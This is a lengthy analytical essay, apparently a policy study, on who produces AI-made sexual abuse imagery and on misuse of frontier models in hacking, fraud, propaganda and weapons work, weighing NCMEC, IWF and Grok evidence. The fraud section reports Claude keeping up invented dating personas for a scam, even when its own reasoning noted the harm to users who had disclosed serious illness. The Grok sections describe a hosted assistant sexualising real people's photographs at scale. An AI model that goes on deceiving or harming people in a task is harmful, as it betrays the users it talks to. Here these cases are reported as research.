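The sources that identify leading models mostly name Stable Diffusion and Flux for images, and Wan for video. These sources are less independent than their number suggests. Europol lists two earlier Internet Watch Foundation reports among its sources, and both organisations watch dark-web forums. Hawkins and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues, and Kamachee and colleagues all relied heavily on Civitai. Still, dark-web offenders, Civitai's hobbyists and the users of a 4chan board are quite different groups, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence that the evidence on all three points to the same few companies.

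That is strong evidence that people who make sexual deepfakes or AI CSAM on their own equipment use open-weight models. They clearly also share fine-tunes in large numbers, and some people will pay for new ones. The evidence that fine-tuning is necessary is weaker, because none of these studies measured how many abusive images involved a fine-tune, and the newest models can copy a face without one. All three groups also consist largely of people who are interested in the tools and talk about them online. A teenager who uploads a classmate's photograph to an app has no reason to join any of these groups, and may not know which model made the picture.

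## Do the official counts show which models produce most of the abuse?

Researchers would need a total count of AI-made sexual abuse imagery, and a way to divide it by type of model, to establish that fine-tunes produce most of it. Studies of forums and model repositories provide neither. The best-known totals concern children and come from two organisations. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the American hotline to which companies and the public report suspected child sexual exploitation. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counts abuse material that its analysts find or receive from others.

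### What the 1.5 million reports contain

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 21.3 million reports for the year. About 1.5 million had some connection with generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 1.5 million as follows.

| What the reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions from Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
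| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file, with no text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to tell what | Over 133,000 |

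The rows add up to about 1.43 million, and rounding could account for the gap.

Only the 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI CSAM, about 0.5% of the total, clearly involve a person who had such material. That figure combines people who made the material with people who downloaded a stranger's images.

The 145,000 reports without a text prompt are the hardest to interpret. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes these users as engaging with or altering an abuse file, while its *The Work Never Stops* (2026) describes them as altering or manipulating it. The first description could cover someone who uploads an existing abuse image to a chatbot that then refuses to process it. That person has probably committed a serious crime, but no AI has made an abuse image. NCMEC still adds these reports to the 7,000 and the 30,000, and concludes that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders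 possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI CSAM. About four-fifths of that total comes from the reports without a text prompt.

NCMEC also counts files, which is closer to counting abuse imagery. Its staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated. Companies flagged only about 11,000 in the same period, although the reporting form has let them do so since October 2023. For scale, companies sent NCMEC 61.8 million files in 2025 alone. There is no published breakdown by model for either the files or the reports.

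### How 485,000 reports became a flood of AI images

In July 2025, the *New York Times* article "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet" reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related abuse material in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) gave a lower count of 440,419, up from 6,835 in the first half of 2024. NCMEC called the increases alarming but did not explain what the reports contained.

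*Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation from January 2026 published in full in The Star, reports that Amazon had been scanning data it had gathered to train its AI models. Its software compared a digital fingerprint of each file with a database of fingerprints of known abuse images, and Amazon reported the matches. Amazon said that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. It had also set the software to match loosely, which produced a high percentage of false positives, so some of the files were not abuse material at all.

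In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, published at Stanford on the day of the Bloomberg story, Riana Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the half-year's reports involved no AI-generated abuse material. She put much of the blame on the reporting form, which has a single "Generative AI" checkbox. NCMEC's technical documentation reserves the box for files that seem to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it for old abuse images in training data, text requests and attempts to upload known material. NCMEC knew this, because Pfefferkorn and her colleagues had interviewed its staff about it in February 2025. NCMEC replied that it was modernising the form, but that companies decide what to put in it, and that Amazon had left out even the files and their hashes.

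Pfefferkorn also concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI CSAM and that reports of it were very low in volume. That conclusion relied partly on a statement to Bloomberg by Fallon McNulty, who heads the CyberTipline, that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". The correction about Amazon is convincing, but the broader conclusion now looks too strong. NCMEC's breakdown, published two months later, includes about 330,000 reports from sources other than Amazon, roughly five times the 2024 total from all sources. McNulty may have meant that the volumes were small compared with Amazon's million. Companies may also have started looking harder, so the increase in reports doesn't establish that abuse rose fivefold.

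The misreading continued after the correction. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper at a leading machine-learning conference, describes the 440,000 half-year reports as reports of AI-generated material. Childlight, a research institute at the University of Edinburgh, headlines an 8,411% global rise in "reports of AI-generated CSAM" in its *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026). That figure compares 4,700 CyberTipline reports in 2023 with more than 400,000 in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

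The percentage exactly matches a rise from 4,700 to 400,000, and 400,000 is what remains after subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million reports from 1.5 million. So Childlight seems to have left out Amazon's reports, which is an improvement. But the remainder still includes other companies' training-data reports and well over 100,000 reports in which nobody knows what the AI did. According to EconoTimes, Childlight itself warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge.

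### What the IWF's analysts found

IWF analysts assess the material themselves, so the charity's figures don't depend on a checkbox. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, found in 491 reports, up from 193 such reports in 2024. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so fewer than one in 600 contained realistic AI material. For still images alone, IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts the AI share at 1%, or 4,586 out of 449,298.

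The number of AI videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The IWF counted 15,036 AI items over the two years, which implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them stills. If so, the number of stills fell by about a third in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025.

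These swings may partly reflect what offenders do. The IWF's analysts have the impression that some people moved from stills to video in 2025, when several open-source video models came out, though the charity doesn't record this. The IWF also cautions that its video total depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports to them. An analyst who finds one productive forum can change a year's figures. The remark about open-source video models is the closest these statistics come to identifying a type of model, and the IWF says only that they "may also have contributed".

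The Internet Watch Foundation says its experts can often recognise a realistic AI image only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. The count therefore probably overrepresents models fine-tuned on images of known victims. Analysts may count a convincing fake of a child they don't recognise as a real photograph. Some files contain metadata that names the model and any LoRAs used to make them, but users can remove it.

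### Why hosted and local models leave different records

American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it. A company that hosts a model has many chances to find such material, because every prompt and upload passes through its servers. OpenAI has said that it reports both uploads and requests, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. It sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier, which made it the largest source of AI-related reports after Amazon. Some of these may concern requests that the model refused. A person who runs a LoRA at home generates no reports, however many images they make. The CyberTipline figures therefore don't show whether frontier models or community fine-tunes produce more AI CSAM.

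The figures also make careful companies look worse than careless ones. A nudify app that never checks its users' uploads will have nothing to report. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but only about 300 sent a report in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. Companies that do report may leave out what investigators need. NCMEC lists 12 companies, including Amazon AI Services, xAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies, for which more than half of the reports lacked enough information to work out where the offence took place. Reports from Amazon and xAI improved in early 2026.

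The IWF's counts are probably biased in the opposite direction, toward open models. Its analysts search places where people share abuse material, including dark-web forums whose members mostly run open models on their own machines. They can't see material that people make but don't share, whether they made it at home or on a hosted service.

The same records could result whether home computers or a hosted service produced most of the abusive images. Suppose, hypothetically, that the authorities have 50,000 reports of requests the service blocked, and a hotline has found 1,000 abusive images from home computers and five that got past the service's filters. If home users made 100,000 images, the service let through 500, and both groups of users shared 1% where the hotline looks, then home computers produced 200 times as many images as the service. But if home users made only 2,000 images and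 shared half of them there, while the service let through 10,000 and its users shared almost none for fear of being traced, then the service produced five times as many. No further analysis of the records could show which was true.

### Images, attempts, users, models or victims

Even with complete records, the answer would depend on what one counted. Fine-tunes would dominate a count of models, because hobbyists have uploaded tens of thousands of them and only a handful of companies build frontier models. But that count would give a LoRA that nobody uses the same weight as one that has made thousands of images. Existing counts of attempts skew towards hosted services, because hardly anyone else records attempts.

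If abuse is counted by the number of users, nudify apps may well rank first because they are so easy to use. But the models behind these apps are mostly unknown, so that ranking would not show whether open or closed models account for more of the abuse.

Local models could easily lead a count of images, since a home user can leave a computer running all night at almost no cost. The IWF sees creators who make large sets of images of the same child, so a few prolific people may account for much of its total. The total also depends on the IWF's counting rules. Of the 4,586 AI images in 2025, 180 were grids that combined several pictures, and each grid counted as one image. A large hosted service with weak filters could also make enormous numbers of images. Outsiders can rarely estimate a service's output, but they could for Grok because it posted its images publicly.

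Files also differ in severity. The Internet Watch Foundation placed 65% of the AI videos it found in 2025 in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Weighting the count by severity would therefore give video models a larger share than counting files does.

Counting victims is arguably the best way to measure harm to real children, but the evidence about tools is weakest for this measure. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified direct victims of AI CSAM from 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. This suggests that classmates and relatives contribute to the harm as well as dark-web specialists, but NCMEC doesn't report which tools the offenders used.

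Surveys suggest there are far more victims. Kale and colleagues cite research by Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, in which one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 reported being a victim of deepfake nudes. About 20 million Americans are that age, so there would be over a million victims if the survey was accurate. Even if it overstated the number tenfold, the 275 identified victims would be a tiny fraction of the total.

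Kale and colleagues also cite two surveys of victims of sexual extortion, in which the offender typically threatens to publish sexual images. Of the American victims, 13% said the offender had used AI to create the material, while 41% of the young Australian victims said someone had digitally manipulated it. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because digital manipulation includes ordinary photo editing.

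Counts from Report Remove, a British helpline that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, have a similar problem. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) counts 397 reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026 that included imagery the child believed was faked. The helpline accepts the child's judgement, and "faked" includes images edited without AI.

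Survey answers also depend on whether people understand the question. In June 2024, Internet Matters (2024) found that 61% of children and 45% of parents did not know or understand the term "deepfake". A questionnaire can explain the word, but people can't report images of themselves that they have never discovered. A girl whose classmates pass around a nudified photograph will probably find out, but a child whose holiday pictures a stranger used to train a LoRA probably won't. Surveys are therefore likely to miss many victims of people who use fine-tunes.

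Few surveys collect details that would help identify the models used. *Into the Light Index* (Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed representative surveys of online child sexual abuse and found that most did not record what kind of person the perpetrator was. Victims are even less likely to know which model the perpetrator used.

### What each source can attribute

| Source | What it counts | What it can attribute to a type of model |
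|---|---|---|
| NCMEC's AI-related reports | Reports from companies and the public, including attempts and training data | At most, activity on the service that reported it; almost nothing about local models |
| NCMEC's labelled files | Images and videos that its staff judged to be AI-made | Nothing, as published |
| NCMEC's identified victims | Children whom someone has identified | Nothing, though the offender's relationship to the child is often known |
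| IWF totals | Realistic AI items that analysts found or received | Nothing in the totals; metadata sometimes identifies the model behind a single file |
| Report Remove | Reports in which a child believes an image is fake | Nothing, and some of the images may not involve AI |
| Victim surveys | People who know or believe that someone faked images of them | Nothing about models; some surveys ask whether AI was involved |
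| Forum and repository studies | Tools that people discuss, share or download | Which open models are popular in those communities; little about hosted models or about people elsewhere |

The official counts therefore don't show whether community fine-tunes or frontier general models produce most AI CSAM, even though many reports come from companies that host frontier models. They also contain no evidence about NCII of adults, because both organisations deal only with children.

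The forum evidence still supports the narrower claim that people who make AI CSAM on their own equipment mostly use open-weight models, often fine-tuned ones. A reasonable guess is that they also make most of the realistic AI CSAM in circulation, since well-run hosted services block many of the requests that people can run freely at home. But this is an inference from what the tools allow, and it would fail if a popular hosted service stopped blocking those requests.

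## What did the mass production of sexualised images with Grok show?

In the winter of 2025–26, Grok produced sexualised images of real people in very large numbers. Grok is a popular general assistant that xAI, a frontier developer, runs on its own servers. Since December 2024 it has been part of the social network X, where users can tag it in a reply and get a public response in the same thread. In late December 2025, xAI began letting users edit images this way, including photographs that other people had posted.

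Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), of Delft University of Technology, explain that Grok made it easier to sexualise a real person and show others the result. This used to require a suitable tool, a photograph to upload, time to make the image in private, and a separate place to post it. On X, the photograph was often already in the thread, and the edited version appeared underneath it.

### Counting the images

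In one of the earliest counts, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found that Grok's account posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour during a 24-hour period in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times (2026) later estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

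The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December. An OpenAI model judged whether each image was sexualised and how old the people looked, and CCDH's researchers checked the images of children by hand, according to Red Hot Cyber. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to depict children. Scaling these counts up to all 4.6 million images gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

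CCDH counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so if a woman asked Grok to edit her own photograph to show her in a bikini, the result would count. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) points out that CCDH's report didn't say how many of the images were made without consent. The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of non-consensual intimate images (NCII).

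The three estimates work out to about 6,700, 8,300 and 11,400 sexualised images an hour. They cover different days and use different definitions, but they are close enough that they are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, examined another 20,000 images that Grok made for 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. About 53% showed people in minimal attire such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The report didn't measure consent directly either, but it found that 97.5% of users who tagged Grok in a reply were replying to someone else's post. That figure covers requests of every kind, at least a quarter of which were for images, but it suggests that people were mostly not editing pictures of themselves.

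The figure for children is less certain than the overall total. It rests on only 101 images in the sample, so by chance alone the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found 30 images of young, sometimes very young, girls and women in minimal attire, a rate less than a third of CCDH's. However, the two samples overlap by only four days, and people can disagree about how old someone looks. A picture of a child in swimwear is also not necessarily illegal abuse material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) therefore goes further than the evidence allows when it refers to "at least" 23,000 CSAM images.

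### Restrictions and investigations

X tightened its rules twice within a week. Governments opened cases just as quickly, but several of the most important were still undecided at the end of 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities opened an investigation |
| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers |
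| 12 January | Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok |
| 14 January | X announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing; California's attorney general opened an investigation |
| June | Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken privacy law |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrowed its investigation |
| 23 November | Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI |
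| 3 December | The European Commission's formal investigation remained undecided |

The January restrictions had some effect. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Verified accounts made 22% of the images before X limited the feature to subscribers, and almost all of them afterwards. AI Forensics objects that X was charging for the capability instead of removing it. The restrictions applied only to Grok on X, and the separate Grok website could still produce much more explicit images and videos, including full nudity and sexual acts.

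Fontana and colleagues measured how much sexualised imagery remained on X by repeatedly sampling Grok's public replies from 19 February to 27 March. They analysed 50,041 conversations in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged likely abuse, and one of the researchers checked every flagged conversation. In 1,526 of the 50,041 conversations (3.05%), a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. The rate is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

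The 53% and 3% figures don't show how much the restrictions reduced abuse, because Bouchaud counted anyone in minimal attire, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only images that a user had asked Grok to sexualise and had no data from before the restrictions. But they found cases throughout the five weeks they studied, so the restrictions had not stopped the abuse. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such material was still available.

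The official cases mostly concern what the companies did to prevent these images. By mid-October Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had decided to focus on X's duties on illegal content and set aside those that specifically protect children from harmful content. Ofcom had found a fault in X's age checks for pornography, which X fixed, but the fault had little to do with Grok.

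Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act assessed Grok, although the Act requires very large platforms to identify risks from their own services. In one report, X classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Her article appeared in the week an EU ban on nudification tools took effect, and she questions whether Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce existing ones.

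Canada's privacy commissioner recommended that the companies suspend the tool until they had protections in place, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. He can't fine companies or order them to comply, and his office used the case to argue for those powers.

Oregon and Virginia make the most serious accusation, alleging that Musk's companies deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users and misled the public about its safety (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). No court has ruled on these claims.

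### Did Grok produce more abuse than fine-tunes?

Grok almost certainly produced more of the publicly visible sexualised images during those weeks than small community fine-tunes did. The New York Times reports that Grok's output over a few days exceeded whole collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. Cui and colleagues gathered about 24,000 items of NCII from a 4chan board in 41 days. At the rate CCDH estimated, Grok made that many sexualised images in a little over two hours.

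The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 4chan collection came from a single board and contained only NCII, while CCDH's total includes bikini pictures that may have been harmless. Applying the 3% rate that Fontana and colleagues found after the restrictions to the 4.6 million images from before them gives a more cautious estimate of about 140,000 abusive images in 11 days. The rate was probably higher before X tightened its rules.

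Nobody can count the abusive images that people make by running models at home, so none of this shows that Grok made more. If a home graphics card takes ten seconds to make an image, 32 cards running day and night could match Grok's 3 million in the same 11 days. Much of what people make at home is also more explicit than what Grok posted on X, where it typically refused to produce nudity but agreed to put people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

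In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the harm to women in the European Parliament is on small, often offshore sites. But they searched for the names of all 720 members on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material, so they were bound to find the harm on sites of that kind. Their headline result, that one in six women members are "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, also uses a broad category. They found manipulated images of eight members still online. Most of the others appeared on pages that linked to a nudify app, or only in search results left over from pages that may never have held an image.

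The evidence that Grok was used to sexualise ordinary people is stronger. Bouchaud's software recognised a public figure in only 6% of images, and Bouchaud concluded that the great majority probably showed regular users or minor influencers. Fontana and colleagues classed 23% of the people in their abusive images as private individuals, 25% as content creators and 24% as celebrities. These shares are rough, since the model that categorised people was right only 52% of the time when checked. In one lawsuit, three teenagers from Tennessee allege that abusers used Grok to make sexual images of minors, in one case from yearbook and homecoming photographs. Many pupils have a photograph online that could be used this way, even though few have a LoRA of themselves on Civitai.

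Grok, a hosted general assistant, produced sexualised images of real people in very large numbers, and its users needed no fine-tune or technical skill. This shows that community fine-tunes do not account for all AI-made sexual imagery.

### Did the size of the model matter?

The number of sexualised images made with Grok doesn't establish that the model's size was the cause. The images came from Aurora, a separate image generator that xAI pairs with Grok, rather than directly from the very large language model that makes Grok a frontier system. Much smaller open models can make similar edits, and the result could well have been much the same if X had connected the same button to one of the image tools that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face.

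The fall in January points to filters instead. The share of images showing people in minimal attire dropped by at least four-fifths in about two weeks, and there is no sign that xAI switched to a smaller model. Filters may not explain the whole fall, because paying subscribers may ask for different things from other users, and some people may have stopped after the publicity. But AI Forensics found that users had been able to get these images with plain requests, without any tricks.

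xAI seems to have invested very little in prevention. Vergnolle cites press reports that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users. xAI had also introduced a mode for adult content on Grok's website in August 2025, months before the flood on X.

*Grok’d*, by the British research group Centre for Information Resilience, compares Grok with ChatGPT, which checks prompts before making an image, and Google's image model Nano Banana, which prohibits sexually explicit content. It says both have been "far less visibly abused at scale", and credits these basic safeguards. Both belong to frontier companies, so if a model's size or general ability were enough to cause mass abuse, they should have been abused on a similar scale.

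Similar misuse of other assistants would be harder to detect, though. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini normally show an image only to the person who asked for it, so researchers can't sample their output as they did with Grok. OpenAI's reports to the CyberTipline indicate that people do try to misuse its services. When journalists tried requests of this kind on Gemini in June 2026, it refused one but produced a demeaning picture of a celebrity in response to another, according to IBTimes UK. These cases show that other assistants can fail, but not how often they do.

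The effect of weak filters is harder to separate from that of instant publication. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok outside X, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. That sample may not represent ordinary use, but it shows that people made abusive images without an audience on X. Publication added a different harm, because the victim and everyone she knew on X could see the image under her own post within moments. Publishing the images also gave other users an example to copy, which may partly explain why requests multiplied in December.

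The main argument for the frontier-first claim is that more capable models bring greater dangers, and this episode gives it little support. xAI already had a service that millions of people used, which most makers of fine-tunes lack. Any company with an audience that large could cause similar harm with a modest image model and poor filters.

Grok was not the only source of such images on X. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X*, for the research group AlgorithmWatch, that the problem of non-consensual AI sexual images there goes much further.

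### Casual users and committed offenders

The Grok evidence and the forum evidence probably differ largely because they cover different groups of people. Committed offenders who make AI CSAM fear being logged, and some of their forums ban hosted tools. Grok's users typed their requests in public, under accounts that X could trace. Many of them probably didn't think they were committing a crime, or didn't expect to be punished. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* argues that Grok's integration with X brought this kind of abuse to a mass public.

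In the Delft data, however, the 1,526 abusive conversations involved 839 users, about 4% of those who had asked Grok for any image. Most of these users appeared only once, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the conversations, and nine users accounted for 20%. The abuse was probably even more concentrated, because the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's replies, and someone who appeared in it once may have made many other requests. CIR also found that prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse, and it could work out at least a partial location for 20 of the worst.

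Some people therefore abuse others persistently without trying to hide. Companies and police can act against them, since a hosted service can suspend nine accounts within hours, but those measures don't stop an offender who runs an open model at home.

When the nearest tool refuses, some casual users will lose interest and others will look for a nudify app, which many could already have used before Grok offered the same thing. The marginal risk of Grok's weak filters is the images that people would not otherwise have made, plus the added harm of posting them directly under the victim's photograph. None of these studies followed the users X cut off in January to see how many went elsewhere.

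## What harm have frontier general models caused, and what worse harm is feared?

The misuse of Grok to make sexual images gives the frontier-first claim little support, but the people who made that claim had other harms in mind. Anderljung and colleagues worried about cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons. By late 2026 there was a long record of people misusing general models in these areas and in fraud. Most of that record comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose investigators look for misuse, ban the accounts responsible and publish some of the cases.

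A company can see only what people do with its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled attackers may choose open models or another provider to avoid being monitored, so Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 in great detail, but Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse.

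The models in those cases were Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are all general and hosted. Only one case in Anthropic's own record of misuse involved its most capable models, the Fable or Mythos-class ones, and the culprits there were trying to copy the model's abilities.

### Cyber intrusion

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations in September 2025 and broke into a handful. Within a year, people with far fewer resources were using similar methods. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Another break-in went from one stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud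 systems in about three hours.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in one month. It also describes a spy whose methods match those of a known Russian group. The spy targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

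*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a year of Anthropic's cases, comprising 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity, according to a summary by Aesop Academy (2026). In about two-thirds of the cases, AI had helped with preparations such as writing malware. The proportion of actors who posed a medium or high risk grew from 33% to 56% during the year. This could mean that attackers are becoming more skilled, or that Anthropic is getting better at catching skilled ones.

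By Anthropic's account, the models mainly contributed labour. None of the operations in its September report relied on a technique new to defenders. Humans still chose the targets and decided how to make money from what they stole, and in several of the most serious break-ins a human directed every step. But each attack now takes less human effort, so one person can attack dozens of victims in parallel.

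Some evidence suggests that AI is also helping criminals find new software flaws. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), criminals were planning a mass attack using a zero-day that Google is highly confident an AI model helped them discover and exploit. The flaw let an attacker with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication. Google worked with the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began. As recently as February, the group had summed up attackers' gains from AI as productivity.

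Google recognised the code as AI-written from its textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and made-up severity score. It doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, but it doesn't identify the model they did use. The case is therefore evidence about language models in general, and doesn't help show whether the risk comes from open or hosted ones.

Attackers specialise general models, but they can do so without fine-tuning. Google saw some experiment with a Claude plug-in that supplies knowledge from more than 85,000 past software vulnerabilities. The plug-in serves much the same purpose as a fine-tune without changing the model's weights.

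It is less clear whether ordinary people are worse off. *Data Insights*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports on polls of US adults that the group ran with the polling firm Ipsos in June and September 2026. There was no detectable increase in the share of adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. This is only partly reassuring, because three months is a short time and any increase that earlier models caused would already be in the June figure. A poll of individuals also misses attacks on ministries and cloud providers, and airline passengers may never learn that someone has copied their records.

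### Fraud and voice cloning

The largest fraud in Anthropic's report is a network of more than 20 dating apps. A studio in China used Claude to build the apps and to pose as the people on them, but advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 users talked to more than 4,700 invented personas and had to buy credits to continue. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three personas, to make video calls to convince suspicious users.

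The studio used Claude for the conversations, a small model from another provider to suggest replies for the hired workers, and an image-editing model to make the profile pictures. The personas' instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed that the studio was deceiving people for money. Claude stayed in character even in a few cases where it noted the harm in its reasoning, including conversations with users who had disclosed a serious illness.

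Other scammers use AI in a more limited way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes groups that used ChatGPT to try to make their messages more engaging and less foreign-sounding. One of them, a gang in Cambodia, ran a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already concluded that such groups were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it.

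Fraudsters mostly use general models, which save them time and improve their English. How much more money they take as a result is unknown. They probably don't need a frontier model. Smaller models can easily write flirtatious text messages, so a cheap open one might have done nearly as well.

Voice cloning requires a speech model, which is narrower than a general model and can be small. Puri's simulations suggest that one person could run voice-cloning fraud on consumer hardware. The companies behind the big assistants would see little of this fraud, and their reports contain little about it. Google did find a pro-Russian campaign that had apparently cloned real journalists' voices and added the fake audio to genuine videos, but its purpose was political. Narrow models probably do most of the damage in voice cloning, as they do in sexual imagery, but the evidence for voice cloning is much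 thinner.

### Influence operations

Investigators often rate influence operations from one to six on the Breakout Scale, where one means the content never left a single community on a single platform. In May 2024, none of the five operations that OpenAI had just disrupted scored above two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). In October 2026, OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America a five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

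ChatGPT doesn't seem to explain the higher score. The Russian operators mainly used it to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign content. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of their published material was original research by staff in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators did use ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and script audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. Still, OpenAI thought the operation "closely resembled" complex operations from before AI.

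The same OpenAI report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers an Iranian campaign that used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The articles reached people because real editors published them. The campaign also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone read.

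Anthropic's cases follow the same pattern. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and almost nobody engaged with them. Anthropic rated this operation a two. It gave a four to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic whose scripts aired daily on a local FM station.

Other campaigns also failed to attract much of an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake think tank that reached relatively few people. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that a Chinese campaign against American data centres had spread beyond its own accounts. Google reported in May 2026 that AI had not given influence operations any breakthrough capabilities.

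General models have made propaganda very cheap to write and translate. But the hard part is getting people's attention, and so far the models have not helped much with that.

### Weapons, surveillance and biology

Some of the gravest cases of misuse fall outside the usual categories. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes a weapons team in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. When a test apparently failed, the team asked Claude why within hours. A consultant in Mali used Claude for most of the engineering on a surveillance system for 25 million phones. Both projects needed a model capable of sustained, skilled engineering, so they support the frontier-first claim better than the scams and propaganda do.

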